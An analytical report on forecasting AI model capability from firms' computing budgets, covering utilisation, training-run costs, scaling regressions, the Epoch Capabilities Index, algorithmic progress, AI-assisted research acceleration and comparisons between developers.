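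The agreement is partly luck, because the chip figure begins three years later than the other two. An older estimate of 1.35× a year for chips gives 4.7× instead, which fits about as well. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the average rate could be quite wrong for any one year.

The trend in training costs depends even more on the starting year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites growth of 2.4× a year since 2016 and 3.5× a year since 2020. Both figures count only the final training run's electricity and its share of hardware costs, and exclude staff and experiments. A firm's total funding could therefore grow much faster or slower than its training costs.

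Longer training runs are one reason for the rising cost, since a firm pays for its chips for more days. But Epoch AI calculated that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods and still finish ahead. On the trend it measured, frontier runs would reach this limit around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers could maintain the growth in computing power only by using more chips at once.

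AI firms may struggle to find enough chips, because the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows only half as fast as frontier training compute. So far, leading developers have coped by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. In Epoch AI's example, two leading firms together start with 20% of that computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with better chips. Since AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, a forecaster should not extend the 5× trend far beyond the next few years.

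### Experiments, final runs and customers

Only part of a firm's computing goes into training the models it releases. A forecaster has to separate the computing used for research from the computing used to serve customers, and then separate the final training runs from the rest of the research.

OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that research took about 60% of spending on computing at Anthropic, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. The figures rely on press reports for Anthropic and on company accounts for MiniMax and Z.ai. These two Chinese firms had far less revenue, so they probably needed less computing for customers.

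These shares can change quickly. Anthropic pools its computing and can move chips from one use to another. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving paying customers accounted for up to 44% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2025 but no more than 27% a year later, even though revenue had grown fourteenfold. Growth in customers did not leave a smaller share for research.

Denain and Wu estimated the share of research computing spending that went to final training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai by reversing the conversion formula. They divided each released model's training compute by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied these by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They compared the total with each firm's disclosed research computing bill. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different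 values for utilisation, price and any undisclosed training compute.

This method gave the 23% share for MiniMax, which had a research computing bill of $141 million, and the 12% share for Z.ai, which had a bill of $216 million. OpenAI's 10% was a share of a much larger bill, about $5 billion in 2024.

These percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's bill covers only computing from outside suppliers, so the true share of final runs may be lower. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

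In the rental example, suppose the firm spends 60% of its $10 billion on research, the same share as Anthropic in 2025. If 10% to 23% of that goes on final training runs, their budget is $600 million to $1.4 billion. At $3 an hour and 35% utilisation, this pays for 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, perhaps spread over several models. The full $10 billion would pay for about 4.2 × 10²⁷, so a forecaster who assumed it all went on final runs would overestimate the computing power used in them by a factor of 7 to 17.

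### Which input matters most

A utilisation of 35% is optimistic, because it is the top of the range Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training. The other inputs are also uncertain. The ranges below for the rental example are rough, and the price range allows for both older contracts and expensive short-term capacity.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 15% | 35% | 2.3 |
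| Final runs' share of research computing | 10% | 23% | 2.3 |
| Rental price per H100-equivalent hour | $2 | $4 | 2.0 |
| Research share of all computing | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |

$10 billion pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in final runs if every input takes its least favourable value, and 1 × 10²⁷, or 15 times as much, if every input takes its most favourable value. Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, in which case the combined range is roughly 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶, a factor of about four.

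Utilisation matters most, because reinforcement learning could make its range much wider than the table shows. In this part of post-training, the model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this work in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about it. If a firm uses half its chip-hours for pre-training at 30% utilisation and half for reinforcement learning at 10%, its average is 20%. The same money then pays for a little over half as many operations as it would at 35%.

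A forecaster can reduce the error by taking utilisation and the share of the budget spent on final runs from the same source. If MiniMax's real utilisation was half what Denain and Wu assumed, its final runs would have needed twice as many chip-hours, and twice the share of the budget, as they estimated. A forecaster who used both of their figures would still get the right number of operations, because the two errors cancel. The same holds for their rental price, so the forecaster should also start from that price and then adjust the result for the rise in rents since their estimate.

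## Estimating how much capability computing power buys

A firm that spends $10 billion renting compute can probably put between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations into its final training runs. Forecasting capability from that number requires knowing how much models improve with more compute. Researchers have studied this by comparing the test scores of many unrelated models, and by comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Their results differ on how much of recent progress came from compute and how much from better methods. The split matters because a firm can buy compute directly, while money spent looking for better methods may produce nothing.

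### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected them so that random guessing earns 0%. To estimate each model's training compute, they multiplied its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. They fitted this equation:

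ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, and y ÷ (1 − y) is the odds of a correct answer. The logarithm of the odds, or "log-odds", is a better scale than the score because a score can't go above 100%, so equal improvements in a model raise the score less as it nears that limit.

The period term measures the effect of methods that spread through the whole field. Release dates are divided into three periods, and the term is the same for all models released in the same period. The developer term measures how much better a company's models score than small developers' models from the same period with the same compute. Mertens and colleagues call this the company's "secret sauce". The model term covers whatever remains, such as the effects of specialisation, fine-tuning or luck.

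A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which gives odds of e^0.79, or about 2.2, and a score of 2.2 ÷ 3.2, or 69%. Doubling the compute adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.24, and raises the score to 56%. For a model that already scores 90%, ten times the compute raises the score only to 95%. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, so the 69% could plausibly be as low as 60% or as high as 76%.

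The same equation can convert the gain from better methods into an equivalent increase in compute. With compute held equal, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 log-odds higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is roughly 3.4× a year. However, the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, so a steady annual rate may be misleading.

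Developers also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Two models that a company trained with the same compute in the same period could therefore score 50% and 78%. This variation makes it very hard to predict a particular model's capability from its budget.

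### Why compute explains a third of the differences but most of the frontier

Compute explains only 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models. Mertens and colleagues attribute a larger share of frontier models' performance to compute, at 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Both results can be true because the first concerns differences among all the models, while the second concerns the performance of individual frontier models.

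Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all models in the sample. Most of the sample consists of modified versions of base models, with 770 models derived from just 211. If ten people fine-tune the same base model, all ten versions are recorded with practically the same compute, so compute cannot explain why their scores differ. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the models of major developers, the share that compute explains rose to 45%.

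At the frontier, compute changed far more than anything else. By their estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, while shared methods improved by a factor of 7.5. The table breaks down the change in log-odds between these two models. It does the same for Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B, each in turn the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15%.

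| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement in the best model, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. For the small models, compute fell by a factor of 50 while the score rose slightly, from 16.6% to 18.0%. When small developers are included, compute fell by a factor of about 8,000. Funding is therefore a much better guide to when a capability first appears than to when it becomes cheap. Safety planners worried about misuse of an existing capability can't rely on high training costs to keep it scarce.

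The result for the frontier depends heavily on the coefficient of 0.79, which comes mostly from small models. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, the coefficient was only 0.47. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 61%, and the 5,000-fold increase would add 1.7 log-odds, about two thirds of the observed improvement. Compute would still be the largest factor, but better methods would account for a good deal more of the improvement than at 0.79. The lower coefficient seems safer for forecasting frontier models, although it is based on only 61 models.

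### Converting compute into ECI points

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Each benchmark has its own α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. From 1,324 scores, the researchers estimated C for 179 models and D and α for 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use compute or release dates, so the capability estimates can't result from an assumption that larger or newer models are better.

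To measure the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues looked within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same training methods and data but differ in size, so the comparison avoids a problem that affects the MIT regression. Across the industry, compute and methods improved together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Within a family, the methods stay fixed. The fitted relation is

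C = k × ln(compute) + b

where k averages 0.168 and b stands for the quality of the methods. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.30 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×. The estimate is extremely uncertain because it depends on k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families. A low k means that compute does little, so better methods must have done more. The resulting range for algorithmic progress runs from 1× to 50× a year.

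Other methods give narrower ranges. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3× a year for pre-training, and of 3.5× and 10× a year for the whole training process. It also reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

Two well-known models allow a rough conversion from Ho and colleagues' units to the ECI points that Epoch AI publishes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the published scale and 0.68 to 0.84 units apart in the paper, depending on the version of Sonnet, so one unit equals 24 to 29 points. With k at 0.168, doubling the compute adds about 3 ECI points, and ten times the compute adds 9 to 11. Across the full range of k, a doubling adds 2 to 4 points.

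The frontier rises by 14 points a year, so doubling compute adds as much capability as two to three months of the industry's progress. The factor of four between the high and low estimates in the rental example is a difference of only about 6 points, or five months. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about how much compute a firm has and still forecast its models' capability tolerably well. For the same reason, a firm with far more funding than its rivals may be only a short time ahead of them.

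The conversion also helps reconcile the two studies. Frontier training compute has grown 5× a year, which by this estimate adds 6 to 8 ECI points a year. Epoch AI measures a trend of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, so compute could account for all of it. This agrees with Mertens and colleagues, who studied only such models. Training compute explains only about half of the faster trend since reasoning models arrived. For example, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 in Ho and colleagues' estimates, despite coming out several months earlier.

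### Better methods cost compute too

At least some algorithmic progress depends on spending, because certain methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A simple forecast that adds a fixed yearly gain from better methods to the gain from extra compute leaves out this dependence.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements gave a gain of less than 2×. Together, the improvements they tested gave a gain of 7.9×, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7×. Some improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying the gains that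 individual papers report will overstate progress.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from switching from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, to Transformers, which process many pieces at once. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute of notable models in 2023 and got a gain of 352×. Developers gained another 3.7× by learning to divide compute better between model size and training data, and this gain also grows with scale. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed only 2.6×.

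Multiplying the three factors gives about 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations might have gained as little as 20× over the same years. So when a well-funded firm gains more from a new method than a poorly funded one, part of the effect a regression attributes to the method may be due to the firm's money.

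The 352× figure is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and a modest error in the measured trend becomes large when the trend is extended to 2023. The study also covers only pre-training and stops before reasoning models. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it would make the annual rate of algorithmic progress depend on which older model is used for comparison. If developers kept training larger Transformers of the same design, their advantage over LSTMs would grow every year without any new methods, while progress in methods measured against the previous year's Transformer would be zero.

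Developing a new method requires compute as well. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments reported in each original paper (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*). A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. For the rest, the number of operations needed grew by about 2.5× a year. The capacity of the hardware the researchers used grew by 2.1× a year, faster than chips became cheaper, so they must have been spending more.

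The amounts are surprisingly small. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 at 35% utilisation could repeat them in 32 hours, for about $100 at the August 2026 rental price. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $2.4 million at the same price. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s.

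This seems to conflict with the billions of dollars that developers spend on research computing. Part of the explanation is that Barnett counted only experiments that the papers reported. The count leaves out failed attempts, most later tests of whether a method still works in a large model, methods that closed developers keep secret, and all post-training. But the figures can also exceed what the discoveries required, because researchers with less compute would probably have designed experiments that used less of it.

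Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues expect that they might slow it substantially. These views are closer than they look, because a researcher can invent a method with a few chips, but getting its full benefit, or in some cases detecting any benefit, takes many. If investment fell, new ideas would probably keep appearing, but the gain from each would grow more slowly. A forecaster who lowers the expected compute should therefore also lower the expected gain from better methods, though by a smaller proportion.

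### Which way the errors push

The MIT data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because nobody had good figures for the compute these models use while working through a problem. These gaps make training compute look more important than it now is. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

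Their compute figures for large closed models are a website's estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 looks too high. It is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, almost as many as $10 billion would buy in the rental example. Even at half the rental price, the training run would have cost nearly all of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and only about a tenth of that spending went to final runs. Overestimating the best model's compute exaggerates how much compute grew, and therefore how much frontier progress that growth explains. If the true figure was a tenth as large, the extra compute would explain 2.1 of the 2.5 log-odds that frontier models gained.

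Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of these estimated models. DeepSeek V3 then replaced GPT-4.5 as the best model, and compute at the frontier grew only about 80-fold, but compute was still the main driver. Random errors in the compute figures make the coefficient too small because they weaken the measured relation between compute and scores.

Saturation also makes the coefficient too small. Benchmarks contain some wrong answers, so even a perfect model may score below 100%. Close to that ceiling, large increases in compute raise scores only slightly. The log-odds scale corrects for a limit at 100% but not for a lower one, which may be one reason the coefficient for large models was only 0.47. Ho and colleagues largely avoid this problem by including harder benchmarks, but few models do well on the newest ones yet, so estimates of their difficulty are uncertain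 and probably too high.

Another error comes from small models that developers train on the output of larger ones. The MIT data include only the small model's own compute, so the larger model's contribution is counted as secret sauce. This understates the role of compute and may explain part of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage. Ho and colleagues exclude such models when they estimate algorithmic progress.

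Ho and colleagues include reasoning models in their capability trend but estimate the effect of compute from Llama models, which have no reasoning training. They may therefore count gains from extra compute, whether used for reinforcement learning or for letting a model think for longer, as gains from better methods. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. It could not separate the effects of more reinforcement learning, more inference and the reasoning itself, because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

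Finally, firms that can afford more compute can also afford better researchers and data. The developer term removes these advantages only if they stay constant, so the estimated effect of compute probably includes some of the effect of researchers and data. This error matters for a regulator who wants to limit chips. It matters less for a forecast that starts from a firm's total funding, because the same money pays for the researchers and data.

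Together, these errors suggest that training compute accounts for about half of current frontier progress, and that some of the other half also requires spending on compute. The MIT figure of 80% to 90% applies to the period before reasoning models became dominant.

### When AI does part of the research

All these estimates come from a time when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems do a growing share of it, a given amount of training compute can yield faster progress than in the past.

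The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

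METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Industry-wide figures from Ho and colleagues also suggest that compute is an unlikely explanation. If methods had kept improving at their old pace, a developer would have had to increase its training compute more than a hundredfold in a year, instead of the usual fivefold, to double the usual yearly gain. A forecast based only on training compute would have predicted about half of the progress Anthropic made.

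Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

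A short run of index scores can also produce a false alarm. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test their method for detecting accelerations. It usually detected a true doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. METR's conclusion is stronger than an index alone would allow, because METR also had interviews, internal measurements and scores for unreleased models.

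Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight, and there is good reason to expect a company to speed up less than its employees feel they do. In a July note, METR (2026) considered researchers who had spent half their time coding and now produced eight times as much code. Under a standard economic formula, their total output would grow to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its earlier level, because the rest of their work had not become faster. If AI mainly speeds up less important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would fall further if AI writes longer programs for the same job.

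Forecasters need to know whether the speed-up can sustain itself. Better models speed up research, which produces better methods, which in turn produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of this loop as the product of three quantities: how much algorithmic progress extra research effort yields, how much more research gets done when models improve, and how much models improve when methods do. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with no growth in staff or compute. If it is below 1, each round of improvement is weaker than the last, and continued acceleration needs more staff, more compute or a stronger loop.

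Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product reaches 1 if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents is 9%. At 14 points a year, a 9% effect would multiply research productivity by about 3.3 in a year, compared with 7.1 at the 15% threshold. When the paper appeared in September 2026, before METR's findings, they already believed that the effect was growing. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

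Even below the threshold, the loop makes research money more productive. An effect of 9% instead of 15% implies a loop strength of 0.6. If that strength stayed constant, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow at least 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would without the loop, given the same growth in staff and experimental computing. Estimates from before 2025 would then be too low for firms with strong internal models. A newcomer with equal funding whose researchers had only publicly available models to help them would get less from its money.

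AI assistance also changes what a forecaster should count as research spending. Running thousands of copies of a model to write and test code requires inference, which adds nothing to the training compute of any released model. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but the speed-up may still have required more spending on inference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included Anthropic's spending on inference for AI agents over time. Those figures are not public, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data from any developer on how much of its research budget goes to inference. Until such data are published, a firm's total computing bill for research and internal use is probably a better basis for a forecast than the compute used in its last training run.

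Faster progress on research tasks may not mean faster progress on other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so. Many research tasks have a quick test of success, such as whether a program runs faster, so AI systems can easily practise on them. Judging whether a contract is sound or a patient has improved takes much longer. The recent speed-up is therefore more reliable for predicting coding ability in 2027 than for predicting performance in law or medicine.

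## Checking the estimate against individual firms

If ten times the compute adds 9 to 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a firm with a tenth of its rival's compute should score about 10 points lower. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so the firm would be eight or nine months behind. A forecaster can test this prediction on the several firms that now have both ECI scores and roughly known budgets.

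### Eight developers compared

Computing capacity is a better basis for the comparison than funding. Google and Meta pay for their AI laboratories out of their other businesses, and Epoch AI collects funding figures mainly for firms that do little besides AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five developers that probably had the most capacity, counting all capacity used for research, training and inference. For Z.ai and MiniMax, the table gives spending on research computing, which Denain and Wu took from company accounts. A dash marks a missing figure.

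| Developer | Capacity, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Computing spending | Best ECI score, end of 2025 | Best ECI score, early August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | About $17 billion in 2025 | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | — | 153.1 | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Over 10 times Z.ai and MiniMax combined in 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | — | 133.0 | 154.3 |
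| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | — | 146.9 | 153.9 |
| Z.ai | — | $216 million on research, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 143.9 | 152.0 |
| MiniMax | — | $141 million on research, year to September 2025 | — | 147.8 |
| DeepSeek | — | — | 146.5 | 154.4 |

OpenAI's figure is a third of the $50 billion it planned to spend on computing in 2026, an amount Epoch AI describes as roughly triple the company's 2025 budget. The scores all come from one edition of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates them as new results arrive. For example, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* now lists that model at 152, two points higher than in the table.

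Among the five firms with capacity estimates, the order by capacity almost matches the order by ECI score at the end of 2025. Only Meta and SpaceXAI change places. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement on a scale from −1 to 1:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of firms and d is the difference between a firm's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9.

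With only five firms, luck alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, because 5 of the 120 possible orders give one that high. The scores from August 2026 are a fairer test of what firms had in December 2025, because new capacity takes six months to a year to show up in models. With those scores the correlation falls to 0.7, and luck would produce one at least that high 12% of the time.

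The choice of firms matters even more. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese developer with less capacity than any of the five firms, released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. Adding Moonshot as a sixth firm lowers the correlation to 0.43. If Z.ai and MiniMax are added instead, it rises to 0.89, and an analyst could honestly report any of these correlations.

The sizes of the gaps are more informative. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much capacity as SpaceXAI, which should give it a lead of 4 or 5 ECI points. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI was 8 points behind OpenAI and Meta was 22 behind, so most of Meta's deficit must have had another cause. Errors in the capacity estimates can't explain it, because even at the low end of Meta's 90% interval (0.6 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents), the expected gap would be only about 5 points.

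### DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its reasoning model R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 at what looked like a tiny cost, and technology shares fell. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. At the rental prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, this much computation would cost between $5 million and $22 million.

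This figure covers only the final run and leaves out experiments, discarded models and staff. If final runs took 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research computing, as they did at the three firms Denain and Wu studied, then the research computing behind R1 cost between $20 million and $225 million. People who concluded that DeepSeek was hundreds of times as efficient as OpenAI were comparing two different kinds of cost, DeepSeek's final run and OpenAI's $5 billion research bill for 2024.

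Comparing individual training runs gives a more modest result. Epoch AI's very rough estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as for R1. That difference should have left R1 about 10 ECI points behind o1, but it was only 3 behind. DeepSeek therefore got roughly five times as much out of each operation as OpenAI did. Part of this advantage came from following OpenAI, which had previewed o1 four months before R1 came out.

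Z.ai and MiniMax also did better than their budgets suggest, though by less. Denain and Wu's shares imply that Z.ai spent about $27 million on final runs and MiniMax about $32 million, compared with roughly $500 million at OpenAI. Spending gaps of that size should put them 11 to 14 points behind. In September 2025, Z.ai's best model was 9 points behind OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had raised its spending by then. MiniMax was also about 9 points behind the best model in February 2026. Each firm did about as well as predicted for a firm with two or three times its compute.

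The two firms have since diverged. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 10 points behind the frontier and MiniMax's M3 was 14 points behind. Their earlier budgets did not predict this difference, but both firms raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January and may have spent very different amounts since.

### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of the Grok models) have had far more money than DeepSeek. The table shows how many ECI points each firm's new model was behind the best model available on its release date, calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

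| Developer | January–April 2025 | July–December 2025 | February–April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.0 (R1) | 6.6 (V3.2) | 12.5 (V4-Pro) | 8.1 (V4 Flash) |
| Meta | 11.6 (Llama 4 Maverick) | — | 6.0 (Muse Spark) | 8.2 (Muse Spark 1.1) |
| SpaceXAI | 5.6 (Grok 3) | 0.6 (Grok 4) | 4.1 (Grok 4.20) | 8.6 (Grok 4.5) |

By July 2026 the three firms were within a point of one another. A single gap can mislead because it depends on what rivals released that week. For instance, DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out one day after OpenAI raised the record by 3 points.

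In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only one point behind the frontier. The next generation, Llama 4, was a serious disappointment, but wasted training compute doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 4 Maverick took 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about two thirds as many as DeepSeek-V3, and the two models have the same score. Maverick was a small model for such a rich company, and it had no reasoning training. Even GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning at the time, was 7 points behind the leader. Meta had also been working on a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and reportedly discussed abandoning it.

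Meta then spent heavily to catch up. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the work. daily.dev reports that Meta planned capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. The first result was Muse Spark in April 2026. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compared with 18 for Maverick a year earlier (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

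By September, Meta had nearly caught up on that index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) ranked the strongest version of the new model behind only two Anthropic models, though Meta had released that version only to selected partners. The public version tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6. In August, however, a Meta employee had told Axios that the company still felt behind the leaders. A forecast based on Meta's wealth in early 2025 would have been badly wrong for about a year and then roughly right.

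Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, though it labels both estimates as speculative. Grok 4 came within a point of the record in July 2025, but GPT-5 beat it by 3 points a month later. By December, DeepSeek-V3.2 had about the same score as Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the training compute. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, SpaceXAI used far more compute than it needed for that level of capability.

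SpaceX later agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, partly to improve its models. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted in August 2026 that Grok 4.7 would beat every model then available. It did not come first in *DAYJOB*, an autumn test by the data company Surge AI in which AI agents search client records for tax problems and prepare the work. Grok 4.7 passed 5.0% of attempts and Meta's newest model, Muse Wonder, passed 6.0%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 3.2%, so Meta and SpaceXAI were at least competitive with firms that had more compute. This is only one narrow test, and all the pass rates were low.

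Total spending also overstates what SpaceX put into the Grok models, because the company rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Start-ups valued before they had a product

Investors valued Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, both founded by former OpenAI leaders, at billions of dollars before either had released a product. Thinking Machines published its first large models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Inkling-Small, the better of the two, scored 150.2, about the same as GPT-5, which was released eleven months earlier. That is a respectable start for a new firm, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the next day, scored 7 points higher. Epoch AI had not scored any Safe Superintelligence model by early August 2026.

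Investors in these firms were betting on the founders, and two firms are too few to judge how often such bets succeed. A forecast of capability over a year or two should give little weight to a high valuation if the firm has no product. Such a firm still has to hire staff, obtain chips and learn from its first failed experiments, as established developers did years ago.

### Why a tenfold gap narrows

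Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a firm with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay competitive. The argument depends on whether an advantage helps that firm more than it helps the leaders. A method that both can use makes both more efficient, so the gap remains tenfold.

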